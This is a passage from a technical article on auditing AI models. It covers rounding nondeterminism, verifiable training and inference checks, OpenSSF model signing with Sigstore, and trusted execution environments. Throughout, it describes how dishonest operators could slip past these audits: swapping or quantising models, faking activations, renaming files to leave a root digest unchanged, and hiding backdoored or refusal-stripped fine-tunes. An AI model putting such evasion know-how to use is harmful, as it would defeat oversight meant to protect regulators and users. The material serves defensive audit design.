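In the second line, the bracket should equal −99,999,999. The nearest float32 numbers are −100,000,000 and −99,999,992, so the computer rounds to −100,000,000 and the 1 is lost. The two lines' results are stored as 3F800000 and 00000000, which have unrelated digests.

To compute a single value, a network may add up thousands of products. Graphics chips (GPUs) divide such a sum among many processing units and then combine the parts. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that GPU models differ in the number and size of these units, so programs divide the sum differently on each GPU model. Delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions.

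A software update can also change the results. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, and a new software version may choose a different kernel for the same operation. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (Chen, 2026) compared two kernels that serving programs treat as interchangeable. Given the same inputs, their results agreed bit for bit in only 8 of the 196 layers tested in a small language model.

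A server can give different answers to the same question even when its chips and software stay the same. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, identifies batch size as the main cause. A server processes several users' requests together, and kernels divide their sums differently for large and small batches. The answer to one user's question can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. The variation is often blamed on the unpredictable order in which a GPU's units finish, but when the company's researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical.

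The researchers asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, with the model set to always pick the most probable next token (a word or part of a word). They got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Because each token depends on the earlier ones, a tiny rounding difference had produced a visibly different text.

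### Repeating the training

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (Berghoff, 2020) proposed a check that works only if these differences are absent. Berghoff, who worked at Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, wanted to stop developers from misreporting their training data. The developer builds a Merkle tree from the network's layout, its starting weights, the training settings, a digest of each training example and the order in which the examples are used, then signs the root. A verifier who receives the data repeats the training and checks that it produces the delivered weights.

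To save effort, the verifier can repeat only some of the stretches between saved checkpoints, as in proof-of-learning. Berghoff has the verifier choose them at random. If the developer has falsified a of m stretches and the verifier repeats v, the developer escapes with a probability of about

e^(−av/m)

If 5 of 2,500 stretches of training are falsified and 50 are checked at random, the chance of missing all 5 is about 90%. A developer can also do a lot of damage in one stretch by reporting an ordinary number of training steps and secretly running many more on poisoned data.

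Berghoff assumes that the recorded information fully determines the result, but the proposed record includes only the random seeds, not the type of GPU or the software versions. Srivastava and colleagues later trained models on three types of GPU with the same software, data order and seed, and the weights still diverged. An honest developer could therefore fail Berghoff's check because the verifier used different hardware.

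### AFTUNE: exact digests and approximate recomputation

AFTUNE, the auditing framework in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, also has an auditor repeat randomly chosen parts of the work, but it allows for small numerical differences. It is meant for a client who gives a cloud provider training data and settings for fine-tuning but never sees the model's weights.

AFTUNE divides the fine-tuning into a grid of blocks. One block might cover four of the network's layers for eight training steps. The provider records the numbers that cross each block's edges, including the activations (the results one layer passes to the next) and the gradients (the signals that travel back through the layers and determine how the weights change). The provider also records the weights and the training program's other stored values at the start and end of each block. Everything inside the block can be recomputed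 from these records, so the provider doesn't have to store it.

Hashing large tensors one byte after another would hold up the training. AFTUNE therefore cuts each tensor X into m chunks and has the GPU hash them in parallel. The ordinary processor joins the chunk digests in their fixed order and hashes the result:

h_k = H(chunk k), for k = 0, 1, …, m − 1

H(X) = H(h_0 ‖ h_1 ‖ … ‖ h_(m−1))

The order in which the GPU's units finish doesn't matter here, because hashing a chunk involves no rounding and each digest has a fixed place in the list. Both sides must use the same chunk size, as with the blocks of a Merkle tree. In the experiments, the chunk size for the language model Llama-3.1-8B was 3,072 numbers.

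The provider sends the digests to the client during the run. Afterwards, the client picks blocks to audit. The check takes place on the provider's premises, inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the provider cannot alter or look into. For each chosen block, the TEE does the following:

1. It loads the recorded tensors, hashes them and compares the results with the digests the client received. These must match exactly.
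2. It repeats the block's calculations, starting from the recorded inputs and weights.
3. It compares its results with the recorded ones and accepts a small difference.

For a recorded tensor y and a recomputed tensor ŷ, the block passes the third step if

‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and τ is the tolerance. The digests prevent the provider from changing its records after it learns which blocks the client will check, while the tolerance allows for rounding.

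The client can audit an answer from the finished model in the same way. The TEE checks the digests of some layers' weights, then recomputes those layers' activations for the question. If the provider had used different weights, the activations recomputed from the committed weights would normally not match the recorded ones.

AFTUNE does need exact recomputation if the provider saves storage by keeping only some checkpoints and rebuilding the others when the client asks for them. A rebuilt checkpoint must match the digest from the original run, so the provider has to use the same hardware and software and only operations that always give the same result. If a layer contains an operation whose result can vary, the provider puts it in its own block and saves every checkpoint for that block.

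The table gives the cost of fine-tuning on 2,048 examples, with medium-sized blocks. The last two models process images.

| Model | Normal training time | Time with AFTUNE | Records stored | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 114.9 s | 134.9 s | 206 GB | 78 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.8 s | 76.1 s | 146 GB | 48 s |
| DINOv2-Giant | 24.1 s | 34.8 s | 19 GB | 26 s |
| ViT-Large | 6.8 s | 8.9 s | 2.9 GB | 15 s |

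By comparison, training ViT-Large entirely inside a TEE took 211 seconds, about 31 times the normal time, and the larger models did not fit. AFTUNE needs more time and storage with AdamW, a training method that stores two extra numbers for each weight. For Llama-3.1-8B, AdamW raised the extra training time from 21% to 33% and the size of the records to 207 GB. Recording inference (running a finished model) made answers 4% to 25% slower and used less than 9 MB per request.

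The storage requirement is large for little more than a minute of training, and checking is also slow. The Llama run has roughly 140 blocks, so checking them all in sequence would take about two hours, though several TEEs could share the work. Most clients would check only a sample. By the paper's calculations, a 5% sample would have an 87% chance of exposing a provider that skipped a quarter of the training steps. A provider that altered a tenth of the weights at a single step might affect only one block, in which case a client who checked half of all blocks would have a 50% chance of finding it.

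The tolerance is safe only if the rounding errors in an honest run are much smaller than any change worth making. AFTUNE tested this by searching for the smallest changes that made a model give a wrong answer. For training in bfloat16, the changes to the weights had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. For inference in bfloat16, the check was unreliable because some changes to the activations were no larger than the rounding errors and could still alter the answer.

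Switching to float32 reduced the honest errors by three to four orders of magnitude, and the paper treats it as the minimum for checking inference. A provider would have little time to work out such changes while a customer waits, but the paper considers this a practical obstacle, not a guarantee. Requiring float32 is a drawback because Chen describes 8-bit arithmetic as a standard way to serve language models.

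### Making the recomputation exact

If two computers could be made to round the same way, the auditor could compare digests instead of allowing a tolerance. Srivastava and colleagues did this for training by having the trainer share some of its rounding decisions.

Both parties calculate in float64 and round to float32 after each layer. This removes most differences, since they begin in the last digits. It fails when the two results are on opposite sides of the midpoint between two adjacent float32 numbers, because one party then rounds up and the other down. Srivastava and colleagues illustrate the problem with float32 sums rounded to float16. The numbers 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 add up to about 23.38281, almost exactly halfway between the float16 numbers 23.375 and 23.390625. Adding them in the order given produces 23.390625 after rounding, while swapping the last two produces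 23.375.

The trainer therefore logs whether it rounded up or down in these close cases, and the auditor rounds the same way. When a result is already very close to a float32 number, the trainer instead logs that the auditor should ignore the direction. The two computers' results may fall slightly above and slightly below that number, and ordinary rounding brings both to it.

With this method, every pairing of three NVIDIA GPU types produced identical weights, both in the full training of ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million weights, and in the fine-tuning of a 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The compressed log was about 96 MB per training step for ResNet-50 and 20 MB for GPT-2. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings per step, so almost all of the log was unnecessary, but nobody could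 predict which roundings would need correcting.

A dishonest trainer who knew the auditor's GPU type could choose how to round in the close cases, and so select among several slightly different models that would all pass. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a weak attack, since every such model still comes from the agreed data and settings. The models they tested are tiny by current standards, and they left training across many machines to future work.

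In *Verde*, Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) instead fix the order of the additions, so they need no log. Most of them worked at Gensyn, a company that wants to let people rent computing power from strangers. Their software library, RepOps, lets a GPU compute the entries of a matrix product in any order, but adds the products within each entry one at a time, always in the same order. Two different GPUs then produce the same bits if both follow the same arithmetic standard.

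A client can use this to settle disputes between providers. It gives the same training job to two of them and compares the digests of their final states. If the digests differ, a referee with a modest computer finds the first disagreement:

1. Each provider sends the digests of its saved checkpoints, and the referee finds the first one on which they differ.
2. The providers repeat the stretch before it, saving checkpoints more often, until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one training step.
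3. The providers send digests for each operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they differ.
4. If they agree on the inputs to that operation but not on its result, the referee carries it out and sees who is wrong.

With 20 checkpoints at each stage, the providers repeat less than 6% of the training. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but if both cheat in the same way, their digests match and no dispute arises. Without RepOps, two honest providers with different GPUs would produce different digests, and the referee would rule that one of them had cheated.

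The fixed order slows the GPU down because it limits how the work can be divided. On an NVIDIA A100, the fixed order added 58% to the inference time of a Llama model with 1 billion weights and 67% to its training time. On the older T4, it added 218% and 374%. For an 8-billion-weight Llama on a larger A100, inference took about twice as long. RepOps also worked only in float32 and on one GPU at a time, whereas developers train large models on thousands.

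For inference, the Thinking Machines researchers removed the effect of batch size by rewriting the kernels so that the order of additions for one request stays the same however many other requests the server is handling. For example, to combine information from 1,000 earlier tokens, an ordinary kernel might split them into four parts of 250 on a quiet server and into fewer parts on a busy one. The new kernel always uses parts of 256, leaving 232 for the last. After this change, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

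The popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang have since adopted this approach, according to *LLM-42* (2026). In LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), SGLang's normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials of one test, while its deterministic mode produced one. *LLM-42* describes how a server can avoid slowing down the whole calculation by generating text at normal speed, checking it afterwards with a consistent calculation, and going back to correct any token that differs.

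These methods make results repeatable on one type of machine. Researchers at Thinking Machines warn that a different GPU or software version may still give different values, so an auditor would need the same hardware and software as the operator to compare digests of outputs.

Chen found a way to make different kernels give the same results, at least for models with 8-bit weights and activations. Such a model multiplies and adds whole numbers, which a GPU can do exactly in any order. The kernels differ only in the last stage, when they multiply the total by the scales used in quantisation and round the result. Chen requantised three models using only powers of two as scales. Multiplying by a power of two changes only a number's exponent, so no rounding occurs until the end and the order of the multiplications doesn't matter.

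The two kernels now agreed in all 196 cases on the layers where they had previously agreed in 8. They also generated identical text for all eight test prompts at each of three model sizes, up to 14 billion weights, whereas before they had not matched on any prompt. The models' accuracy at predicting text changed by less than half a percent on a standard measure. Chen ran all the tests on one type of GPU. A model requantised after the audit would also need its own reference digest.

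Recomputing a quantised file from its source has the same problem. Liu and Tsai (2026) found in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that one compiler setting can change the file's bytes and that none of 198 popular model repositories recorded the full build environment.

### Checking a service by its outputs

An auditor that has the tested checkpoint but cannot read the weights on the operator's server can still compare outputs, as in the data trust's fallback check. The 80 answers about Feynman show why comparing whole texts would not work. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) introduces a finer comparison called Token-DiFR.

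To choose the next token, a language model first gives every possible token a score. The server adds random noise to the scores and picks the highest. The noise comes from a seed, so if the operator and the auditor agree on a seed, the auditor can recreate the noise exactly. The auditor then feeds the service's answer into its own copy of the model and calculates, for each token,

δ = (highest score in the auditor's calculation) − (auditor's score for the token the service returned)

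with the noise included in both scores. If the service chose the same token as the auditor's copy, δ is zero. Suppose that the auditor's copy gives "Queens" 9.31 and "New" 9.29. A service that returned "New" has a δ of 0.02, which rounding could easily explain. If it returned a token with a score of 6.00, δ would be 3.31, which points to a different model or different settings. Because the auditor scores each token after the service's own earlier tokens, one harmless difference does not spoil the rest of the comparison.

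One token is weak evidence, so the auditor averages δ over many. The auditor sets the threshold by testing set-ups it accepts as honest, such as the right model on different GPUs. Karvonen and colleagues tried the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, using about a million tokens for each set-up. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest parties.

The researchers measured how well the averages separated honest from altered services while allowing false alarms for at most 1% of honest batches. On their scale, 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When the service had secretly quantised the weights to 4 bits, Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens. Smaller changes took more text to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 tokens when the service stored the model's working memory of the conversation in 8 bits. For the largest model,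 the standard method could not reliably detect a slight increase in randomness when the honest set-ups included different GPUs.

Another method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's internal values, called activations, and needs far fewer tokens. The operator's server compresses the activations for each token into a few numbers and sends them with the answer. The auditor does the same with its own copy of the model and measures the distance between the two sets of numbers. The method detected 4-bit quantisation with a score above 0.999 from two tokens.

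TOPLOC, an older method, has the server send a compressed form of the 128 largest activations from the last layer. In the hardest test of 8-bit working memory, where the two sides used different GPUs, TOPLOC needed 32 bytes per token to reach a score of about 0.999, and Activation-DiFR needed 7.25. Karvonen and colleagues also report that TOPLOC's original design, which used one fixed threshold for all models, failed to detect small changes such as quantisation.

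Activations alone do not show that the model generated the answer. An operator could write any text, run the audited model over it and send the genuine activations. Token-DiFR prevents this by also requiring the text to contain the tokens that the model would have produced with the seed.

The main experiments did not include a lightly fine-tuned model, such as one that an operator had trained to stop refusing requests. A model that behaves differently only after a secret phrase would be even harder to detect, since its other outputs could look normal. The rates that Karvonen and colleagues measured apply to the changes they tested, not to every change in the weights.

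Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, reduce the auditor's work further, so that it doesn't have to run the whole model. The server commits to all its activations with a Merkle tree. The client picks a random value in the output and asks for the activations and weights that produced it. If φ is the fixed function that the network applies to each sum, the client checks that

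a_j = φ(w_1j a_1 + w_2j a_2 + …)

where a_j is the chosen value, a_1, a_2 and so on are the activations that feed into it, and the w's are the weights of the agreed model. It then picks one of those activations and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the question itself. Isolated checks at random places worked badly, because the activations of a substitute model tended to go wrong only in the later layers.

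The server's part takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. In experiments with an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the test always distinguished models that behaved very differently. Its formal guarantee covers only such models, so the test offers little assurance against light fine-tuning. The test also reveals some of the weights, so if they must stay secret, the auditor would need a TEE, as in AFTUNE, or a zero-knowledge proof.

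### Why a tolerance gives weaker evidence

A comparison of full SHA-256 digests never fails an unaltered file and practically never passes an altered one. When the check allows a tolerance, the auditor has to choose an error rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a regulator that tested 500 honest services would wrongly accuse about five. Raising the threshold would spare some of them, but more altered models would pass, as already noted for the data trust's output check.

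More data reduces errors from chance, but not those from a lasting difference between two honest set-ups. Karvonen and colleagues found that one widely used program, when running the largest model, produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit working memory. They excluded it from the set-ups they counted as honest, and noted that users must decide for themselves which differences are acceptable. *IMMACULATE* has the auditor measure every run against an ideal full-precision calculation as a common reference point, but somebody must still decide how large a distance is suspicious.

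Even the smallest workable tolerance can hide faults. Chen put five kinds of rounding error into the last stage of an 8-bit calculation and checked the results. The checks allowed outputs to differ by one step (the gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers), the smallest tolerance that would accept two correct kernels. Four of the five errors passed every check in all 4,704 tests because they never changed a result by more than one step. Only requiring exact equality could have exposed them, and correct kernels can meet that requirement only if their scales are powers of two.

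Small differences can also add up. If an operator changes a model a little each month and compares each version only with the last, every comparison could stay within the tolerance while the model moves far from the audited one. The auditor should therefore always compare the service with the original checkpoint, and identify that checkpoint by its digest.

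## Signed lists of file hashes: OpenSSF Model Signing

A regulator that compares files or outputs with the audited checkpoint needs the auditor's reference digest, and must be sure that nobody altered it in transit. The auditor could read one digest to one regulator over the telephone, but this wouldn't work for a model of several files that thousands of companies download. With digital signatures, the auditor instead keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. A program calculates a signature from a message and the private key, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to exactly that message. The auditor can then send the digest and its signature over an untrusted channel. The verifier must still get the public key over a trusted channel, but only once, however many digests the auditor signs.

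OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a format for signed lists of a model's file hashes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, developed it with engineers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) announced the first stable version of the software in April 2025, in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) named the signature format that June, in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

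### One signature for the whole folder

Suppose the auditor has tested a model that consists of six files:

| Path | Contents | Digest |
|---|---|---|
| config.json | Number of layers and other settings | d1 |
| model-00001-of-00003.safetensors | First part of the weights | d2 |
| model-00002-of-00003.safetensors | Second part of the weights | d3 |
| model-00003-of-00003.safetensors | Third part of the weights | d4 |
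| model.safetensors.index.json | Which tensor is in which weight file | d5 |
| tokenizer.json | Vocabulary | d6 |

The auditor could sign each file separately, but Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) objects that users could then mix signed files from different versions. An operator could combine the audited weights with an older tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid. Signing a single archive of all the files would prevent mixing, but a user who needed only some of them would have to download and hash the whole archive.

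OMS signs a manifest, which is a list of the model's files with the digest of each. Signing works as follows:

1. The program hashes each file, by default with SHA-256.
2. It writes the manifest, pairing each file's path with its digest.
3. It signs the manifest with the private key.
4. It saves the manifest, the signature and the information needed to check them in a new file, such as model.sig.

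OpenSSF Model Signing keeps the signature outside the model's files, so signing leaves them unchanged. Putting the signature inside a weight file would change that file's bytes, and every model format would need its own way of storing one.

The verifier first checks that the signature on the manifest is valid and comes from the expected signer. It then hashes the files on its own disk, builds a second manifest and compares the two. With M for the signed manifest, s for the signature and M′ for the new manifest, the model passes if

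Verify(public key, M, s) = valid, and M′ = M

Red Hat's demonstration used Granite 3.2, a small language model from IBM. After signing the model, the tester deleted config.json and ran the check again, which failed with the message "Signature mismatch". The message is misleading, because the signature was valid and only the files had changed. A regulator who saw it would need to compare the two manifests line by line to find out whether the weights or a settings file had changed.

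### File order, paths and extra files

Two computers may list the same folder in different orders, so the software sorts the manifest alphabetically by path. Sigstore's documentation for *model_signing.hashing* explains that paths start from the model's folder. The manifest therefore still matches if the whole folder is moved, but not if a file inside it is renamed.

A register of audited models might prefer one digest per model to a whole list. The project's code has produced such a root digest by joining the files' digests in sorted order and hashing the result:

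root = H(d1 ‖ d2 ‖ d3 ‖ d4 ‖ d5 ‖ d6)

This calculation leaves out the file names. Suppose the folder also contained an outdated configuration called config_old.json. An operator could rename config.json to config.bak, and config_old.json to config.json. Sorting the files by name would still put their contents in the same order, so the root digest would not change, but the model would load with the outdated configuration. The swap would be visible in the full manifest, which lists each digest with its path. A register that stores one digest should therefore use a digest of the complete manifest, including the file names.

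An extra file also causes a mismatch, since the new manifest has an entry that the signed one lacks. This is useful because programs sometimes load extra files automatically. The Stable Diffusion web UI, for example, used to replace part of a checkpoint's weights if there was a separate VAE file beside it.

By default, the software ignores files that belong to git, a version-control system, and a signer can exclude others, such as a README. A program that uses the software can also give it a list of the only files to hash. The verifier needs to use the same settings as the signer, which the software can detect automatically. A regulator should still check that the signer excluded nothing that affects the model, such as a chat template.

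Saving the weights again can break the match even if every number stays the same. Safetensors is not a canonical encoding, so a different program may write a different header for the same tensors. Splitting the weights into two files instead of three also changes the manifest. Sigstore's documentation mentions hashing individual tensors as a possible later feature, mainly for speed, but the software currently hashes only files or pieces of files.

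### Ordinary keys and Sigstore identities

The signature file may include a copy of the public key. A verifier who relied on that copy would repeat the Linux Mint mistake, because an attacker could alter the model, sign it with a new key and include the matching public key. The software therefore has no default verification method. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the user must always configure how to check the signature, for example by supplying the signer's public key.

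A certificate is a statement by an organisation, called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular holder. With certificates, a verifier that deals with many signers needs a trusted copy of only the authority's key instead of every signer's key.

With both methods, the signer has to protect a private key for years, and anyone who steals it can sign altered models. Sigstore, an open-source signing service that OMS uses by default, avoids long-lived keys by relying on online accounts:

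1. The signer logs in to an account with Google, GitHub or Microsoft, and the provider confirms the signer's identity to Sigstore.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity.
3. The signer's program signs the manifest with the temporary key.
4. Sigstore records the signing in a public log, and the program saves the certificate and proof of the log entry with the signature.

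The certificate is valid only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, but users can verify the signature after the certificate expires. They have to specify the identity they expect, such as the auditor's email address, and the provider that confirmed it.

The auditor no longer has a key to guard, but the scheme now depends on the security of the auditor's account, the identity provider and Sigstore. Someone who took over the email account could sign any model as the auditor. The software also supports signing with an ordinary key on a hardware device. An auditor that signs only a few models a year might reasonably prefer this, with the device always kept in the office.

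### What the public log adds

Sigstore's log is append-only, so people can add entries but cannot change or remove old ones. It is a Merkle tree, so a short list of digests can prove that it contains a particular entry. For a billion entries, the proof needs about 30 digests, or 960 bytes. The software checks this proof whenever somebody verifies a model signed through Sigstore.

A dishonest employee of the auditor could sign an altered checkpoint and give it to one operator. If the employee signed with an ordinary key, the auditor might never find out. A Sigstore signature passes only with proof that it is in the log, where the auditor can see an entry it did not expect. The altered checkpoint will still pass until the auditor notices and warns people, so Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to watch the log for their own identity.

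The log also makes the signing public, which may not suit a developer with an unreleased model. An organisation can run a private copy of Sigstore instead, but then outsiders cannot watch for unexpected signatures.

### The CoSAI guidance

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends OMS, with one signed manifest for all of a model's files. CoSAI is an industry group whose members include Google, NVIDIA, Microsoft and IBM. The document is guidance rather than a formal standard, and CoSAI's governing board approved it on 29 September 2025.

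Most of the advice is about when to sign and check. The developer should sign as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the weights between training and publication. Signing again at publication is worthwhile. Anyone who fine-tunes or quantises the model should sign the result as a new model. Users should verify the files right after downloading them and ideally again just before loading them into memory.

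CoSAI distinguishes a claim that a model has a certain digest from claims about how the developer made it or how it performs. Somebody other than the developer could sign a performance claim, such as a test score, as a separate statement. This would suit an auditor, who could sign both the manifest and the test results for the same files. OMS does not yet have a standard way to do this. Version 1.1.1 signs only the list of files, and OMS's developers plan to add fields for descriptive information later.

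### The cost of hashing a large model

Hashing is the slowest part of both signing and verifying, because the program has to read every byte. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, timed it for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion weights that took up 8.6 gigabytes in their tests. Hashing the model on an ordinary processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, while saving it to disk took 34 seconds. At the slowest of these hashing rates, a 140-gigabyte checkpoint would take about seven minutes to hash.

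Seven minutes hardly matters to a regulator who checks a model once a month, but it matters more to an operator that follows CoSAI's advice and checks the files every time a server starts. The web UI's developer faced the same problem on a smaller scale and let users reuse old digests or turn hashing off, which weakened the check.

OMS can save time by splitting files into 1-gigabyte pieces and hashing the pieces in parallel. For a single 140-gigabyte file, the manifest would then contain 140 digests instead of one. The software also supports BLAKE3, a hash function that works in parallel without this step.

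Gan and Ghodsi's system, Sentry, loads the weights into GPU memory, hashes them on the GPU in blocks of 8,192 bytes, and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree. Its fastest method was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the CPU. The highest figure is for SHA3, a hash function that CPUs compute slowly. With SHA-256, for which many CPUs have special circuits, the best result for GPT2-XL was about 52 times as fast, on an NVIDIA A100. The comparison also favours the GPU because the CPU hashed the model in sequence instead of splitting the work among its 64 cores.

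Sentry produced identical digests on four types of GPU. This is what one would expect, since hashing involves no rounding.

A Sentry digest covers tensors in memory, so it will not match the SHA-256 digest of the file they came from. The auditor would have to record the Sentry digest separately. The model digest also leaves out the tokenizer and configuration. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the person running the check is honest and wants to detect tampering by others, but a dishonest operator could skip the check.

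### Adoption by 2026

NVIDIA has made the most extensive use of OMS. Since March 2025, it has signed all the models it publishes on NGC, its online catalogue of models and other software, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Signed models have a badge on their pages, and users can download the signature and check it with the OMS software.

Users who follow NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* download the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate from NVIDIA's servers. An intruder who controlled those servers could replace all three. A regulator could guard against this by obtaining the certificate once, confirming it with NVIDIA through a separate channel, and keeping that copy for later checks.

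Other companies are at an earlier stage. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but its *Signature verification* describes signing as experimental and warns of changes that could break existing uses. Red Hat's *Technology previews* lists model signing and validation among features that customers can test before full release. The OMS package was still in "alpha" in October 2025, although its developers describe its programming interface as stable.

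OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, automatically signs each model when somebody uploads it, using the uploader's Kaggle identity. This is easy for users, but the site both confirms the identity and makes the signature, so an intruder who controls the site might be able to sign altered models in any user's name. Signing eliminates the risk of a compromised distributor altering a model only if the developer signs the model before the distributor receives it, although CoSAI's guidance claims that signing eliminates this risk completely.

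### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that whoever controlled a particular key or account signed these exact bytes. For example, NVIDIA's catalogue includes a signed copy of Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files, but not that Meta confirmed they are the ones it trained.

A valid signature does not prove that the model is safe, because a developer can sign a model that has a hidden backdoor. CoSAI notes that a signature does not prove performance, fairness or robustness either, since these depend on the training and the data.

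A developer's signature doesn't show that anybody audited the model. The auditor has to sign a manifest of the files it tested, and the regulator has to check that the signature is the auditor's. If the regulator accepted the developer's signature instead, the developer could sign a new checkpoint after the audit, and it would pass the check. The auditor's signature stays valid even if the auditor later finds a fault in the model, so the regulator also needs an up-to-date list of the models the auditor still approves.

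A signature on files does not show which model is running. For example, NVIDIA's packaged software for serving models, NIM, downloads its own copy of the weights and checks it with ordinary checksums. Following NVIDIA's instructions, the user then downloads a second copy and verifies the signature on that one. This confirms what NVIDIA published, but it does not directly check the files the server loaded.

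The signing software leaves it to users to require a check before deployment. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces an early tool that does this for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on groups of servers. When someone starts a program with a certain label, the tool verifies the model's signature and blocks the program if the check fails. This protects an honest operator from tampered files, but it cannot reassure a regulator who distrusts the operator, because an operator who controls the servers can leave off the label.

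### A proposal to sign every stage

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending signatures from the training data to each answer a model gives. It is an Internet-Draft, a working paper that an individual submitted to the IETF. It is not a standard, and its expiry date was 2 October 2026.

Sharif's scheme is a chain of signed records. The first contains a Merkle root of the training documents, and the next contains a digest of the weights. If somebody quantises the model, another record gives the digests before and after, the program used and the size of the errors in each layer. A deployment record then links the weights to a key that the server uses to sign every answer. Each record includes a digest of the one before it, so an inspector can follow the chain back from an answer to the training data.

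The quantisation record would help a regulator link a quantised model to the audited checkpoint. However, the draft calls for hashing the tensors "in canonical order" without defining that order, so two programs that follow it could produce different digests for the same weights.

The signed answers also don't prove that the audited model produced them. Each contains the digest of the deployed weights, but the server inserts that digest itself. An operator who controls the signing key could therefore run a cheaper model and put the audited model's digest in its signed answers. The deployment record has a field for a hardware report that might prevent this, but the draft does not explain how the hardware would confirm which weights produced an answer.

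### If the signature method becomes weak

The ordinary keys that the OMS software supports are based on elliptic curves, and its example uses the common curve P-256. Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* has no post-quantum signing option. Sharif's draft also uses P-256, notes that a quantum computer could break it, and leaves a replacement to future versions.

If attackers learned to forge these signatures, they could sign a false manifest in the auditor's name, but they still could not make altered weights match a genuine SHA-256 digest. A regulator that had already stored the auditor's manifest could therefore keep checking files against it, and the auditor could re-sign the same manifest with a post-quantum method without rehashing the model.

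## Tying the hash to the running model: Attestable Audits and Modelwrap

An operator can keep a folder of files that passes every signature check and still answer its users with a different model. To rule this out, the check on the weights has to run in a part of the server the operator cannot interfere with. Two published systems use special hardware for this. Attestable Audits, a research prototype from 2025, links each answer to the audit result of the model that produced it. Modelwrap, which the company Tinfoil uses in its commercial service, checks the weights whenever a server reads them from disk.

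### Trusted execution environments and attestation

AFTUNE's checks run inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called an enclave, which shields a program from other software on the same machine. The processor encrypts the TEE's data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only to compute on it, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and a program called the hypervisor manages them. Without a TEE, whoever controls the hypervisor can read and change everything in those machines. Early TEEs protected single programs and had little memory. Newer types, such as AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, protect a whole virtual machine, which can be large enough for a language model.

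Isolation alone does not help a regulator, because the operator still chooses which software to start in the TEE. The regulator also needs attestation, which works as follows:

1. When the TEE starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. Engineers call the resulting digests measurements.
2. The hardware signs the measurements with a private key that nobody can extract from it.
3. The regulator checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificates, then compares the measurements with those of the software it expects.

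According to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*, the signed document for a Nitro Enclave contains SHA-384 digests of the image file (the software package from which the enclave starts), the Linux kernel and the application. If the operator starts the enclave in debug mode, these digests are all zeros, so the document is useless as evidence.

Computers start up in stages, and attestation can cover them by having each stage measure the next. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an IETF document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, gives the example of a program in read-only memory that measures the bootloader before starting it. The bootloader then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. The whole chain depends on the first program, which nothing has measured, so the manufacturer has to vouch for it.

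Birkholz and colleagues also distinguish the manufacturer from the "reference value provider", who supplies the measurements that a verifier should expect. A manufacturer often fills both roles. In an audit, the auditor would provide the expected digest of the weights.

### Why attestation at start-up misses the weights

If the image file contained the weights, the start-up measurements would cover them, but including them is inconvenient for large models. An enclave can need memory several times the size of its image, so Attestable Audits transfers the weights after the enclave has started. Tinfoil also loads weights after start-up, so that it can use one image for many models.

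In both cases the weights are loaded after the hardware has taken its measurements. An operator could therefore start the approved software, load any weights, and get the same signed report. To prevent this, the measured software has to check the weights. The report then shows that the check was in place, and a regulator who has examined the software knows it would have rejected the wrong weights.

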